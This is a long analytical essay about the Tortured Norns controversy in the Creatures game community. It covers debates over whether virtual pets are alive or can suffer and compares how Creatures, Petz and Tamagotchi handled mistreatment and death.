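AntiNorn is also the only source for the ages of the people who threatened him. He told Frauenfelder that the large majority were children between 12 and 16, and that he found it a little sad to see them so full of hate. He did not explain how he knew their ages, which an email doesn't show unless the sender mentions it. The claim also flattered him, since it made him the calm adult in the story. It is still plausible, because many players were young. In *Long ago and far away* (snowcalico, 2004), a former member of the newsgroup looks back on posting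 there in 1998, admits to having been a brat, and wants to give that younger self "a good slapping" for some of the things said to others. Another member replies that they regret taunting someone in the group about five years earlier. So some young people did behave badly in this newsgroup, but this doesn't show that most of the threats to AntiNorn came from them.

According to Fanlore, which took this from a page on the players' wiki, Steve Grand was pleased that the site had made people ask whether it was possible to torture his creatures, but displeased that they cared more about the norns' feelings than about AntiNorn's. The second complaint is a strong one, because whatever one thinks about norns, nobody doubted that AntiNorn could feel pain, and people who thought cruelty was wrong were describing in detail how they would like to torture him. AntiNorn said he found most of the hate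 mail funny, but the people who sent it couldn't have known he would.

### The petition and the protest groups

The organised opposition was milder than the emails. Its best-known figure was a player called Eagle Woman, who coordinated the Creatures-United Tribe website. She started a petition to remove Tortured Norns from the Worldwide Norn Association webring. A child following the ring from a page about baby norns could come across AntiNorn's pictures by accident, which Eagle Woman called "emotional child abuse".

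Her objection, as Frauenfelder reports it, was about harm to children. It does not depend on whether norns feel anything, so someone who thought of them as cartoons could have signed. Her request was also modest, since the site would have stayed online for anyone who wanted to visit. Some members of the newsgroup shared her worry about access. According to Creatures Wiki, they accepted that people could play the game as they liked, but pointed out that programs for blocking unsuitable websites might let these sites through because Creatures was a game. They also feared that abusing norns could lead to violence against real animals.

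Eagle Woman told Frauenfelder that she had about 60 signatures, and the owner of the webring did not act on them. Sixty is few compared with the 100,000 or more copies already sold in the United States, but only some players were online, and fewer would have heard of the petition.

AntiNorn said the number was low because many people in the newsgroup thought the petition was meant to remove his site from the web altogether, and that Eagle Woman's supporters had advertised it that way. If he was right, a fair number of players disliked censorship more than norn torture. He also said that Eagle Woman had never contacted him, and that he would probably have left the webring if she had asked. That was easy to say afterwards, and Frauenfelder does not give her side.

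Creatures Wiki records several attempts by other opponents to bring the site down by complaining that it broke its host's rules. AntiNorn told Frauenfelder that, to his surprise, GeoCities had not contacted him about the content, so either the complaints had not yet begun or they had had no effect. He said he had not heard from CyberLife either.

A group called Equal Rights For Norns also protested. It may have overlapped with the Rights for Norns Society, the newsgroup subgroup, but the accounts do not connect them. Very little is known about what either group did besides protest. The argument over Tortured Norns led players to discuss whether norns were alive, and AntiNorn contributed an essay on what counts as norn torture.

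Both groups named only norns, and many players seem not to have extended the same concern to grendels. Tsunamiracle, another reader of SplurgyA's history, followed the community from a distance after the worst of the fighting. This reader recalls that players who condemned cruelty to norns often tolerated the killing and abuse of grendels, especially when they could say they were protecting their norns. Grendels had a few dedicated defenders, who objected that the makers had set them up as villains and put their eggs in places with little food and plenty of disease. Other readers recall that when a grendel in the first game tried to tickle another creature, the program turned the tickle into a punch, so some apparent attacks may have been attempts to be friendly.

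### After the dispute

AntiNorn stayed despite the hate mail. According to Fanlore, the community shunned him, but snowcalico remembers him as one of the frequent posters of 1998, along with Lis Morris and Slink, two of the most respected geneticists in the game. He seems to have become a regular whom many people disliked.

In *Anti Norn?* (redhammer), a newsgroup member who had been looking for the Tortured Norns site "for ages" asks whether anyone has kept a copy. Another member can suggest only a page that the Internet Archive saved in August 2000, when Tortured Norns had an address at HomeCreatures, a site devoted to the game. If this was AntiNorn's own site, by about two and a half years after the petition he had moved it from a general web host to one that belonged to the Creatures community. In that case, at least some of the community's members no longer minded being associated with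 him, or never had.

From 2001, norns could also reach strangers' games by themselves through Docking Station. Tsunamiracle had heard stories of players breeding or training creatures to be as violent as possible, and of those creatures turning up in other people's games and causing trouble. Another reader of SplurgyA's history, Smantie, was sent a fluorescent norn that could only walk backwards, then found out about Tortured Norns and was too scared to let any more in.

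By 2011 the quarrel had mostly died down. *My Thoughts On Norn Torture* (2011), written by a player who arrived after it was over, reports that AntiNorn had left, that other torturers were still active but much less vocal, and that the defenders of norn rights had mostly gone quiet too. Interest in the games had also faded, so fewer people were left to argue.

According to Tsunamiracle, the remaining players are more relaxed about dying norns and treat deaths as a normal part of testing a new genome or world. One fairly popular add-on produces creatures with scrambled genes, many of them terminally ill or dead on arrival, and casts the player as the manager of a rescue service. In its story mode, if the player boasts of having killed a creature on purpose, the character in charge is disgusted and the add-on removes itself from the game. Tsunamiracle points out in the discussion of SplurgyA's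 history that the player can reinstall it immediately, or can lie and ask for another creature.

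## The argument over whether norns are alive and can suffer

In 1997 Steve Grand asked the players in alt.games.creatures whether they thought norns were alive. He was due to speak at a conference in two weeks on whether software could ever be alive, and wanted at least a straw poll. He told them he had meant to make norns "real living things, or as near to it as I could get", but that his own views were complex and hard to describe. Eight years later the player nornagon (2005) reposted Grand's message in *Are they alive?* and asked what everyone thought now. By then Grand had written in his book *Creation: Life and How to Make It* that he thought norns were alive but probably not conscious.

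### Whether norns are alive

In *Book Review: "Creation"*, the blogger WriterOfMinds (2025) explains that Grand's argument starts with the human body. A body constantly swaps atoms with its surroundings, so a person can't be the same lump of matter as twenty years ago. The arrangement of the atoms lasts, much as a ripple crosses a pond while the water mostly stays where it is. Grand defines life as "patterns that persist by metabolizing and reproducing". If only the pattern matters, a computer could contain living things. Norns turn simulated starch into simulated energy and pass on their genes, so Grand counts them as alive.

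Some players did not accept that a norn has a metabolism. In nornagon's thread, emmel doubted that anything virtual could have one. He gave no reason, but the cheese in the game contains no energy, and the computer's electricity runs a starving norn as well as a fed one. WriterOfMinds suggests that a program's metabolism could be its use of computing resources. This fits norns poorly, because a norn does nothing to obtain processor time and loses none by going hungry. Grand's better argument would be that cheese matters inside the norn's own world, where an animal without food runs down and dies. Whether this is metabolism or only a model of it depends on whether it matters what a creature is made of, which the two sides already disagreed about.

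Another player, bd, objected that living things must collect and process energy, whereas a norn could gain a mutation, as the Highlander breed had, and "run free of its environment". The blog post *My Thoughts On Norn Torture* requires living things to vary by inheritance, to need food and to be able to die, but it applies these tests to norns as a group, so one odd breed doesn't matter. Similarly, nobody doubts that mules are alive, though they are nearly always sterile. A weaker form of bd's objection still holds. A norn needs food only because of its genes and the rules of the game, so a copying error can remove the need, whereas physics prevents any mutation from freeing a real animal from needing energy.

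bd and nornagon also thought the norns' world was too limited. bd said it prevented norns from evolving into a different kind of organism, and nornagon pointed out that no norn would ever plant seeds or harvest grain. emmel replied by asking what would happen to humans in a very restricted environment. This is a good question, because people confined to a cell couldn't harvest grain either. But some of the limits are in the norn itself. Its brain chooses from a short, fixed list of actions, and breeding can't add farming to that list.

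Thomas Boschloo, another player, proposed a test in which people would control some norns using only the norns' own limited senses and actions. If observers couldn't tell these norns from ordinary ones, the ordinary ones should count as alive. bd replied that a human at a keyboard could also imitate a rock. The test fails because a living thing can hide most of its abilities, so a perfect match shows only that the human did no more than a norn can do.

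Most of this argument is about how to define "alive". Norns meet Grand's definition, or come close, but they don't meet stricter ones. People who admired the norns often hedged for this reason. Zucconi writes that norns were alive, then that they were at least intelligent, and then that perhaps they were neither but could certainly learn. Grand's own descriptions of *Creatures* also varied. Salon (2002) quotes his claim that it was probably "the closest thing there has been to a new form of life" in four billion years, but according to Stanford's *Creatures* page, he called it a "frivolous but popular piece of entertainment software" in 1997.

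Even if norns are alive, that settles little about whether torturing them is wrong. Yeast metabolises and reproduces, but few people object when bakers kill it. A norn with no brain would still turn starch into glucose until the starch ran out, so it could meet Grand's definition of life without being able to register a slap. *My Thoughts On Norn Torture* says both that norns are alive and that torturing them is fine.

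Grand sometimes failed to separate the question of whether norns are alive from the question of whether they can suffer. Creatures Wiki quotes him as saying that anyone who does something disgusting to a norn while believing it to be in some sense alive "is probably sick". But on his own view a norn can be alive and feel nothing, so a player could believe that a norn is alive without believing that it suffers. His remark would be more convincing if it were about people who hurt norns while believing that they feel pain.

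### Grand's reason for thinking norns are not conscious

Grand thought that a mind, like a living thing, is a pattern, so he couldn't deny that norns have feelings simply because they are software. He argued instead that norns lack imagination, which conscious animals have. In the passages that WriterOfMinds quotes, he describes norns as "locked into a sensory-motor loop" and without the "capacity to imagine". A norn senses something, acts, and senses the result, but it never pictures something that isn't there.

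This is largely right as a description of norns. They don't plan or remember particular events. The closest exception is sleep, when a norn's brain processes inborn instincts such as eating when hungry. But these lessons come from its genes, and the norn doesn't make up any of its own.

It is much less clear why a creature should need imagination to feel anything. A possible clue comes from the interview *Steve Grand*, in which Nason reports Grand's theory that every map in the cortex must always be thinking about something. A map is a region of the brain's outer layer that handles one kind of information. If it receives no signals that need attention, it generates its own, which Grand thought explained daydreams and inner monologue. A norn's brain has nothing like this, so a norn presumably has neither, but that doesn't show that it can't feel pain when slapped.

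WriterOfMinds objects that a person in a fever dream has lost most of their higher faculties and still suffers from moment to moment, which suggests that having an experience doesn't require reflecting on it, remembering it or imagining anything. But a fever dream is full of imagery, so Grand could say that the imagination is still working. A sudden bad cramp would be a better example, since it can drive out every thought and still hurt. Grand could reply that someone with a cramp keeps the capacity to imagine even while not using it, but he would then have to explain how an unused capacity determines whether someone feels pain.

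The same reasoning led Grand to deny that insects, starfish and many other animals are conscious. WriterOfMinds finds this troubling because it permits people to ignore what happens to such creatures. Boschloo had raised a similar problem in the 2005 thread: if someone crippled an insect until it had no more senses than a norn, would it be right to feel bad for the insect, as some people did for tortured norns? Anyone who says yes but still thinks norns feel nothing needs to identify some other difference between the two.

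Whether a norn can suffer may depend on what it is made of. WriterOfMinds accepts that life might be a pattern but doubts that experience is one. Experience might depend on something physical in brains, such as electric fields. If so, an ordinary computer could only simulate it, and a norn would feel nothing however much imagination its designers gave it. WriterOfMinds doesn't claim to know this, and is sceptical of both the claim that machine intelligence can be conscious and the claim that it can't.

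Grand's conclusion may well be correct, then, even though his reason for it is weak. The norn's design supports his claim that it cannot imagine, but his claim that feeling depends on imagination is about minds in general, and he would need evidence from humans and animals to support it. Creatures Wiki quotes him as saying that the players who set up adoption agencies for AntiNorn's norns "may have been overreacting", which fits his view, though he was glad of the sentiment.

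### Pain without trauma

*My Thoughts On Norn Torture*, a 2011 post on the blog Abnormal Diversity, argues that norns really do experience the unpleasant emotions of torture while it lasts, which Grand denied. It argues that torturing them is acceptable anyway because they recover completely.

The argument begins with the claim that most of the suffering in torture comes from the psychological trauma afterwards, and that torture would be "much less problematic" if it caused only immediate suffering. This is plausible for people, who may have nightmares for decades. But suppose a vet operates on a dog without anaesthetic and then gives it a drug that removes every effect of the operation on its mind. Sparing the dog months of fear is a real benefit, but the operation was still horrible for the dog while it was going on, and the drug would not excuse a vet who had done it for fun.

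An animal that dies under torture suffers no trauma afterwards either. By this reasoning, the fatal beating of Slave that AntiNorn recorded would have been worse if he had stopped before it killed her. One could answer that her death was a further harm, but then something other than pain and trauma matters too.

Having no sense of the future may even make pain worse. If a norn feels pain, it can't take comfort in knowing that the pain will end, as a patient in a dentist's chair can. So Grand's observation that norns live in the present supports the blogger's case less than it might seem to.

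The blogger next claims that nothing can traumatise a norn, because norns lack classical conditioning, the kind of learning that makes a rat afraid of a tone it has often heard before a shock. They have only operant conditioning, in which reward and punishment make an action more or less likely. The blogger adds that other parts of trauma require an even more complex mind. Learned helplessness, for example, requires keeping track of what one has tried, and losing faith that the world is just requires having a view of the world.

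The published design of the first norns mostly supports the claim about conditioning. The blogger thought that norns in the third game could learn to like or dislike individuals, but their "friends and foe" lobe doesn't work, which supports the argument. Norns with the lobe that players repaired would need to be assessed separately, because they might learn to fear an individual.

There is a bigger problem with the claim that a tortured norn, once calm, is no more distressed than one whose owner was always kind. The blogger allows that the tortured norn may have some "weird learnt behaviors", and these can hurt it later even if it feels no fear. If a player slaps a norn at enough meals, it learns to avoid food and goes hungry, and hunger is one of the states the blogger counts as suffering.

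Some norns also never calm down. Creatures Wiki's definition of norn torture includes altering a norn's genes so that it is always afraid or in pain. Such a norn spends its whole life in the immediate suffering that the argument leaves out.

Finally, the blogger argues that immediate suffering is sometimes acceptable because norns experience it anyway when they eat something rotten, neglect their own needs or are punished. But these pains mostly teach the norn something that helps it stay alive, and the fact that some pain is unavoidable doesn't show that adding more is harmless. Children fall over while learning to walk, but that doesn't make it all right to push them.

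The no-trauma argument is therefore strongest for a short beating that leaves no lasting habits. To extend it to what AntiNorn did, the blogger would have to show that the norn's drives return to normal and that its changed brain connections do not cause it more distress. Even then, someone who thinks norns feel pain would still have to justify the pain itself.

### AntiNorn's comparison with ordinary norn keeping

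AntiNorn also wrote an essay about the ordinary treatment of norns, "A definition of Norn Torture?". According to Creatures Wiki, which doesn't list his analogies, he used "real life" ones to examine the attitudes of some keepers towards their norns and towards him. His taunt on Creatures Wiki about Slave's drunken descendants gives some idea of how he argued, since his point there was that his critics had made norns miserable too.

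An argument by analogy would probably run as follows. Norn keepers slap their norns to train them, breed them for looks and experiment on their genes. People do similar things to dogs, farm animals and laboratory mice, and most do not call it torture. Anyone who calls AntiNorn a torturer should therefore explain how their own hobby is different. This is a reconstruction, and the essay may have used quite different comparisons. In his 1997 post, Grand had already teased the newsgroup about its "barely ethical recombinant DNA research on the poor things".

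If the comparison holds, it could be as much a reason to condemn the keepers as to excuse AntiNorn. Many people think it is cruel to breed dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe, though the practice is common. Someone convinced that editing norn genomes was similar might stop editing them and still object to Tortured Norns.

A keeper who slaps a norn for eating a poisonous plant is trying to keep it alive, while AntiNorn wanted his norns to be in distress. But the slap releases the same chemicals in the norn whatever the player's purpose, so if only the effect on the norn matters, AntiNorn has a point about any single slap. That point doesn't extend to beating and starving a norn from the minute it hatches. To show that this was no worse than ordinary keeping, he would have had to show that well-kept norns spent about as much of their lives with pain and hunger levels as high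 as those of his norns, which is hard to believe.

### A very small moral weight

Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in animals and computer programs, argues in *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?* that game characters differ from animals in degree rather than in kind. He therefore disagrees with how Abnormal Diversity and AntiNorn's critics frame the question, as though norns either suffer or don't. He reasons that neither a transistor nor a single neuron feels anything, but that both kinds of parts can combine into something that pursues goals and reacts to damage. He compares human sentience to a boulder and writes that a present-day game character might be a grain of sand.

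Many people would reply that a difference of degree can still have a threshold, below which there is no experience at all. *We might one day create virtual worlds with characters as intelligent as ourselves* (2022), an article from the University of Essex, treats the question as all-or-nothing. Characters might be moral entities, or they might be mere bits in a database, deserving no more concern than the characters in a word processor. Tomasik (2014) argues in *Do artificial reinforcement-learning agents matter morally?* that people who think this way should still give some probability to a program's having experiences, unless they are certain it has none.

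If a norn matters a millionth as much as a dog, or has a one-in-a-million chance of mattering as much as a dog, then the five million norns of mid-1998 (a generous estimate) would together count for about as much as five dogs. The millionth is invented, and using a billionth instead would make the total much less than one dog. Tomasik's argument gives a reason to think a norn's moral weight isn't zero, but it doesn't provide a way to measure that weight.

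His criteria suggest which characters matter more. In an interview that Hot Air reposted as *This guy thinks killing video game characters is immoral* (2014), he dismisses the Goomba, a walking mushroom in the Super Mario games, as arguably no more complex than an object bouncing back and forth. He gives more weight to a character that plans its moves to avoid being shot. In his essay, he also looks for a measure of how well the character is doing, such as hit points, and for learning from reward and punishment. He would give the most weight to a character that represents its experiences as good or bad and makes that information available throughout its brain.

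Norns have several of the features on this list. They learn from reward and punishment, which most game characters do not, and their drive levels feed into the parts of the brain that recognise situations and choose actions. They don't plan, but by Tomasik's standards a norn should still matter more than nearly any other game character of its time. That is a low standard, because he ranks the game characters of his own day well below insects and suggests that they may be comparable to plants.

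The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2011) takes the opposite view, that game characters have no interests of their own that being shot or stabbed could set back. But a norn's behaviour does tend to bring about certain states, such as being fed. Pogge would need to explain why these aren't interests, probably by saying that the norn doesn't care whether it is fed. Tomasik would need to show that the norn's behaviour amounts to a faint kind of caring, but many other things would then qualify. He admits that search engines and corporations also act as though they had goals. The philosopher John Searle objected that views like Tomasik's lead to the absurd conclusion that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. Tomasik accepts that conclusion. He also warns that people may favour game characters over search engines just because the characters look more like animals. Norns had big eyes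 and fur, so they were likely to benefit from this bias.

Critics of Tomasik's essay have often objected that game characters don't monitor their own states well enough to be conscious. He answers that emotion has several components, including evaluating events and preparing to act, and that valuing only the monitoring is like deciding that only the manager of a team matters. His answer would strengthen the case that norns can suffer, since they monitor themselves very little beyond being able to learn words for their drives. But a critic can agree that the other components are useful and still think that nothing hurts until some part of the brain registers it.

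Tomasik discounts some shows of distress, because an actor who screams on stage is not in agony and a programmer can make a character scream without simulating anything like pain. His test is whether the character would have reacted differently if the player had treated it differently. A norn's cry passes because it accompanies changes in her chemistry that affect what she does next. AntiNorn's recording of Slave's death fails because it plays the same way every time. On this view, replaying the recording would do little or no harm, whereas downloading Slave and slapping her might do a very small amount.

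### The objection that "pain" is only a label

The reply to Tomasik that applies most directly to norns is that their "pain" is only a name. If the makers had called it "chemical 1" in all their manuals and never used the word "pain", norns would have behaved exactly the same, and fewer buyers might have worried about them. Tomasik himself gives a related warning that human-sounding names for states in a game's code shouldn't make anyone think the code is more complex than it is.

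This refutes arguments based on the chemical's name, such as the promise of real "feelings" on the game's box, but not arguments based on what the chemical does. Whatever the chemical were called, a slap would still raise its level, and the norn would still learn to avoid whatever it had been doing.

The objection can go further, because very little of what the chemical does is specific to pain. Boredom works by the same general scheme. If a designer swapped the two names, the manual would describe an animal that becomes bored when somebody slaps it and feels pain when it has nothing to do, and the animal would learn just as well. Little in a norn makes chemical 1 pain rather than boredom, apart from the events that raise it and the facial expression that goes with it. Someone who claims that norns feel pain in particular would need to point to something else.

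Tomasik can accept this, because he cares whether a state is good or bad for the creature, and boredom is bad too. For him the important chemical would be the one called punishment, but the same doubt applies to that name. The chemical strengthens the connections that count against an action, and "brake" would describe this equally well. For Tomasik, working as a brake might already be a very faint form of something being bad for the norn. His opponents think that a state is bad for a creature only if it feels bad, and that a brake can work without feeling like anything.

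More facts about norns would not settle the argument, since both sides can agree on every chemical and connection. Tomasik warns that people tend to stop caring about a system once they can see how it works, and that vivisectionists once cut open animals without anaesthetic because they believed the animals were "just machines". Players who had read the norn genome could trace each step from a slap to a changed connection without finding a feeling, but this doesn't show that norns feel nothing, since a complete account of a dog's nerve cells wouldn't list any feelings either.

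## What the makers let players do to their pets

Players could slap a norn because Steve Grand and his colleagues had put slapping into the game. PF.Magic gave players of its Petz games, Dogz and Catz, a water bottle instead, and the animals could run away from an owner who treated them badly. Players probably took some of their ideas about mistreatment from what each game allowed and how the creatures responded.

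### Slapping as part of ordinary play

*Playing God*, an Unwinnable essay by a player who was fourteen in the summer of 1997, lists spanking as one of only four ways to parent a norn. Players who condemned norn torture therefore needed a way to tell it from ordinary discipline.

Creatures Wiki begins its article on norn torture with a dictionary definition of torture as severe physical pain inflicted "as a means of punishment or coercion". This definition fits the dispute badly. A slap for ignoring an order is a punishment meant to make the norn obey, so it meets every part of the definition except perhaps severity. AntiNorn beat hatchlings for no offence and wanted nothing from them, so by this definition he was arguably not torturing them. The wiki then switches to calling norn torture "the abuse of norns", which leaves open what counts as abuse.

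Players seem to have judged the treatment of their creatures mostly by its purpose. One reader of SplurgyA's history of the affair had norns so inbred that their hearts failed right after birth, and kept them alive by "constant defibrillation". Few people would call this torture, though it may have prolonged whatever is bad about dying for a norn. Another reader bought the game after reading the history and said the highlight was beating a grendel "ruthlessly" to keep the norns safe, while the grendel repeated that it disliked "god". Someone else in the discussion found this so funny that they thought about getting the game too. The protective purpose evidently excused a lot, and it must have helped that the victim was a grendel.

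Creatures did little to correct players' mistreatment of norns. A norn could die from slapping, but it couldn't leave its owner, and the owner could hatch another egg. Players did see that a norn slapped too often or at the wrong moment learned the wrong things. They therefore learned to think of mistreatment mainly as incompetent parenting, a lesson that offered nothing to those who hurt norns on purpose and didn't mind how they turned out.

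### Grand's responsibility as a maker

Grand had foreseen such a player. In early notes on the norn concept, quoted by Creatures Wiki, he described something that a naturalist would want to study, a father would want to teach soccer, a granny would want to dress up, and "a complete b***ard to butcher mercilessly". The wiki treats this as a prediction of norn torture, but it is also a list of people who should find the product appealing, which makes the butcher an intended customer. Grand may have been joking, or he may have chosen an extreme example to promise players complete freedom. Even so, the list fits poorly with his later view that someone who did disgusting things to norns while believing them alive was "probably sick".

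The wiki doesn't date the notes. They may come from the unpublished design documents that Grand put online in 2003, which TreeSprite announced to other players in *Steve Grand's Creatures Archive!* (2003). According to the website talonbrave, a playable prototype with bird-like norns existed by March 1994. If the notes are older than the prototype, Grand was thinking about the butcher more than three years before Tortured Norns.

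Others soon raised ethical questions about the game, though not always about the norns. In *The mad scientists at work*, Elliott (1997) describes a conference talk at which Grand won over sceptical researchers. Elliott then turns to the players' welfare, asking how attached people become to their creatures and how they feel when the creatures die, "especially from neglect".

WriterOfMinds, reviewing Grand's book *Creation* in 2025, complains that he never considers whether it was acceptable to build so much suffering and danger into the game. Grand writes that the norns' diseases were "pretty gratuitous", but the book's chapter on safety deals with whether artificial minds might harm people. He also describes how an Australian couple emailed him a baby norn with a crippling mutation, and he repaired her genes and sent her back. He doesn't discuss his decision to include mutations.

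I think this criticism is strongest on the diseases.

Pain was part of how norns learned, and they could hardly have evolved in new directions without mutations, so both had a role in what Grand was trying to build. By his own account, the diseases had none. He can answer that norns are not conscious and so nothing suffered, and WriterOfMinds admits to thinking better of him because he believed this. But WriterOfMinds isn't sure that norns lack consciousness, and adds that the people who raise them "certainly feel things about them". The owners' feelings count against the diseases even if norns feel nothing, but only up to a point, since a sick norn also gave a caring owner something to do, and some owners may have enjoyed nursing one.

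WriterOfMinds also rejects in advance the excuses that Creatures did good by making people ask interesting questions and that the players were responsible for whatever happened to the norns. AntiNorn chose to be cruel, but the company had supplied the grendels he handed his norns to and sold a kit for editing genes.

Grand does not appear to have replied to this criticism. The nearest thing to an answer is in *Φαντασία*, his account of Phantasia, the artificial-life project he has worked on for more than a decade. He says there that with Creatures he wanted to make beings that people felt they "could legitimately care about", so he shouldn't lie to them. This explains why a norn's hunger had to do something inside the norn instead of just appearing on its face, but not why norns had to fall ill.

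The new creatures live in a nature reserve near an English village. The reserve's fictional founder wanted to care for neglected animals from old fantasy stories. The setting sounds gentler than a world with grendels, but Grand says he chose it because he and his supporters like "cozy" places. He also tells players that there are no rules and everything is up to them, which presumably includes how they treat the animals. When a Guardian article compared him to a programmer in the television series Black Mirror, Grand's only response in *Ooh, apparently I'm still alive!* was to joke that he would try not to kill anyone.

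He wants the creatures in Phantasia to imagine the future. Phantasia's *Welcome back part 2* also describes social emotions that let a creature infer that its mother is sad, feel bad itself and bring her a present. If he succeeds, he can no longer say that his creatures feel nothing because they lack imagination. The project is far from finished, and in April 2026 its home page listed build 0.1.0.

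### How Petz reacted to mistreatment

The Mary Sue's *Lost to Time* traces the idea for Petz to the outcry over Night Trap, a video game in which vampire-like figures murder teenage girls. The Petz player had a hand-shaped cursor, much as in Creatures, but the hand could not slap. Players disciplined a pet by squirting it with a water spray bottle. In *Socially Intelligent Virtual Petz*, Frank, Stern and Resner (1997) call this the "SPCA-approved method", after the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. They don't say when or where the society approved it, but they were clearly thinking about how people should treat real cats and dogs.

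Petz had no gauges for hunger or mood, so owners had to judge how a pet felt from its behaviour. An underfed pet grew thin, started hunting and became aggressive. A frightened one might hide, or cower and shiver, and the animals could yelp in pain. Players also could not adjust a pet's internal settings as they could a norn's, according to *Petz*, Elliott's companion page on the series. Owners therefore saw plenty of distress but had little way of finding its cause. The designers Resner, Frank and Stern (1997) write in *Issues of Autonomous Character Design* that it matters more for a pet to look intelligent than to be intelligent.

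The makers put much of their effort into relationships. *Multiple Character Interaction Between Believable Characters* (Frank and Stern, 1998) describes pets that form attitudes towards each other and towards their owner. A pet that came to see its owner as an enemy would misbehave, ignore the owner, bark angrily and eventually run away. The paper recommends making this depend on personality, so that a timid character loses trust at the slightest provocation and an easygoing one only after severe abuse. A pet also got angry at an owner who abused its friend, and was pleased when the owner disciplined its enemy.

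Neglect had similar results. After a few days without attention, a pet began to whine for it. If the owner still ignored it, the pet acted more and more neglected, misbehaved to get noticed, and eventually ran away for good. Frank and colleagues wanted the owner's actions to have consequences because they thought this gave the relationship some value.

Stern (1999), in *Virtual Babyz*, reprints a letter from a fourth-grade teacher who was using Catz to teach children to care for an animal. One child, whom the teacher describes as among the more disturbed in the class, squirted the cat repeatedly until she ran away. The other children were angry with the child, and the teacher asked PF.Magic how to get "poor Lucky" back. She called the incident a wonderful lesson and noted that no live animal was involved.

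The incident resembles the Tortured Norns affair on a small scale, including the anger at the person responsible. The child had used only the tool that the designers provided for humane discipline, which suggests that replacing a slap with a squirt doesn't prevent cruelty, since either can become abuse when repeated. But the cat could leave, unlike AntiNorn's norns, and its departure ended the abuse and made it obvious to the whole class that something had gone wrong. The letter is a single case, and Stern chose it for a paper about his own company's products, so it doesn't show how often such things happened.

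Pets could also run away from players who had done nothing cruel. In another of the letters, ten-year-old Caitlin writes that she has adopted five cats on a friend's computer but visits so rarely that she is sure they will run away. She is crying as she writes, though partly because she can't have the new game at home. The rule was based on how much attention a pet got, so a child without the right computer could lose her pets just as an owner who didn't care could.

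### Why Petz did not die

Petz grew from puppies and kittens into adults and then stopped ageing. The design team argued repeatedly over whether the pets should die, as norns and Tamagotchis did. Some thought that immortality would make an owner's time with a pet less precious. But Resner and colleagues report that early focus tests and customer feedback suggested most people would be put off by responsibility for a pet, or by knowing that it would eventually die and cause them grief.

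PF.Magic also ran an informal poll on its website:

| Should virtual Petz die? | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| No | 65% |
| Owners should be able to choose | 30% |
| Yes, eventually | 5% |

The people who answered the poll were visiting the website of a product whose animals didn't die, so it probably underestimates how many others would have accepted death. Still, 95 per cent did not want their pets' deaths forced on them. After long discussions with the marketing department, the team decided against it.

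This was a commercial decision, but there was also a humane case for it, because some players might have taken a virtual pet's death very hard. One of Stern's correspondents had bought Dogz after her parents had her sick old chihuahua put down. Another wrote that she had recovered from anorexia because she wanted to see her virtual dog Tupaw grow up.

Running away was a compromise that made the consequences of mistreatment easier to bear, since an owner could lose a pet but never had to watch it die. The class could imagine Lucky safe somewhere else and write to ask for her return, whereas a starved norn was plainly dead. Petz players learned that hurting or ignoring a pet betrayed a companion, who might stop tolerating it, but they learned much less about what the mistreatment did to the animal itself.

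### The Petz community

Players built a large community around the animals. POMS, a project that preserves the community's resources, says the developers encouraged players to make websites and send each other pets. It also describes kennels, show clubs and trading groups. Many sites offered pets for "adoption", the game's own word for acquiring a pet. An adoption page was therefore usually a way to share animals and doesn't imply mistreatment, whereas the adoption agencies for AntiNorn's norns were there to rescue them.

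The evidence that Petz players campaigned against abuse is very thin. It seems to consist of one recollection, more than twenty years after the event, by a reader of SplurgyA's history. The reader remembers being about eleven or twelve and running a page with a younger sister on Angelfire, a free web host. They offered pets for adoption and had an "anti abuse" website. The reader doesn't say what was on it, whether they had heard of any actual abuse, or whether other players had similar pages. More such sites may well have existed, because Hansmeyer writes in *Ballz & Linez* that most Petz websites of the period were on Angelfire and GeoCities and are "now lost to time".

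Petz players were therefore not necessarily kinder than Creatures players, or less concerned about abuse. But the design of Petz may have made a version of Tortured Norns less likely. An abused pet could run away, and players who modified the game mostly changed the size, position and colour of the balls and lines that made up a pet's body. That would have made it harder to share an animal like Slave, whose suffering was built into her blood and genes.

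### Water instead of slaps in the children's games

The makers of *Creatures* dropped the slap when they designed for younger players. According to MobyGames, players of *Creatures Adventures* (1999) rewarded a norn by tickling it and disciplined it by spraying it with water, which norns disliked. On its shop page for *Creatures Village*, a later set that combines this game with its companion, *Creatures Playground*, GOG tells players to care for their norns, explore with them and "most of all, love them!" Tsunamiracle, a long-standing follower of the Creatures community, believes players can't hit norns in either game and considers the spray "still bad, but not as terrible as spanking".

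The company removed spanking after the dispute over AntiNorn, but there is no evidence that the dispute caused the change. A company making a game for young children had an obvious reason to remove it anyway.

Replacing the slap with water may have made little difference to the norn, because water worked as discipline only if the norn found it unpleasant. The change matters more if the concern is what children learn, as it was for Eagle Woman when she objected to Tortured Norns. A child playing these games still learned that it was acceptable to correct an animal by doing something unpleasant to it, but not that hitting was the way to do it.

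## Tamagotchi deaths and the grief that followed

Unlike PF.Magic, Bandai let its virtual pets die. A neglected Tamagotchi could die in an afternoon, and a well-kept one usually lasted only a few weeks.

### How the toy worked

The first Tamagotchi was a plastic egg on a key ring, with a small black-and-white screen and three buttons. According to the official Tamagotchi site's instructions for a reissue of the original, the creature hatches about five minutes after the owner sets the clock. One button selects an action, another carries it out and the third cancels.

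A Tamagotchi's program kept a few counters for things like hunger and happiness, which ran down over time, and had nothing like a norn's neural network or body chemistry. When the pet needed something, the toy beeped. One of eight or ten icons then showed what care it needed, according to Unpublished's *How Tamagotchi Trained Millennials for the Era of Needy Devices*, and a late response usually did less good than a prompt one. The owner also had to clean up droppings, give medicine and discipline the pet. Its upbringing determined which adult it became. Wolf counts seven possible characters in *11 Fascinating Facts About Tamagotchi*.

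The game ran in real time and the first version had no pause, according to Seung (2019) in *From the Collections*, an article for the Hong Kong museum M+. This made the toy especially demanding. Norns froze whenever their owner closed the program, but a Tamagotchi kept getting hungry in a drawer. It died if its owner ignored it for more than five or six hours of the day, according to Lawson (1997) in *Tamagotchi*, a New York Times report from the toy's third week in American shops. A school day, including travel, is longer than that, so a child could not safely leave the pet at home unless somebody there was willing to look after it.

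Good care could only delay a Tamagotchi's death. A marketing executive at Bandai America told Lawson that a carefully nurtured pet could live about 30 days, and some in Japan were said to have lasted nearly three months. Smithsonian Magazine's *Keeping Tamagotchi Alive* (2021) gives an average of 12 days for a well-kept pet. A spokeswoman for Bandai France admitted in The Irish Times' *A matter of life and death* that her own rarely lived more than a week. The figures may differ because owners had different levels of skill or different versions of the toy.

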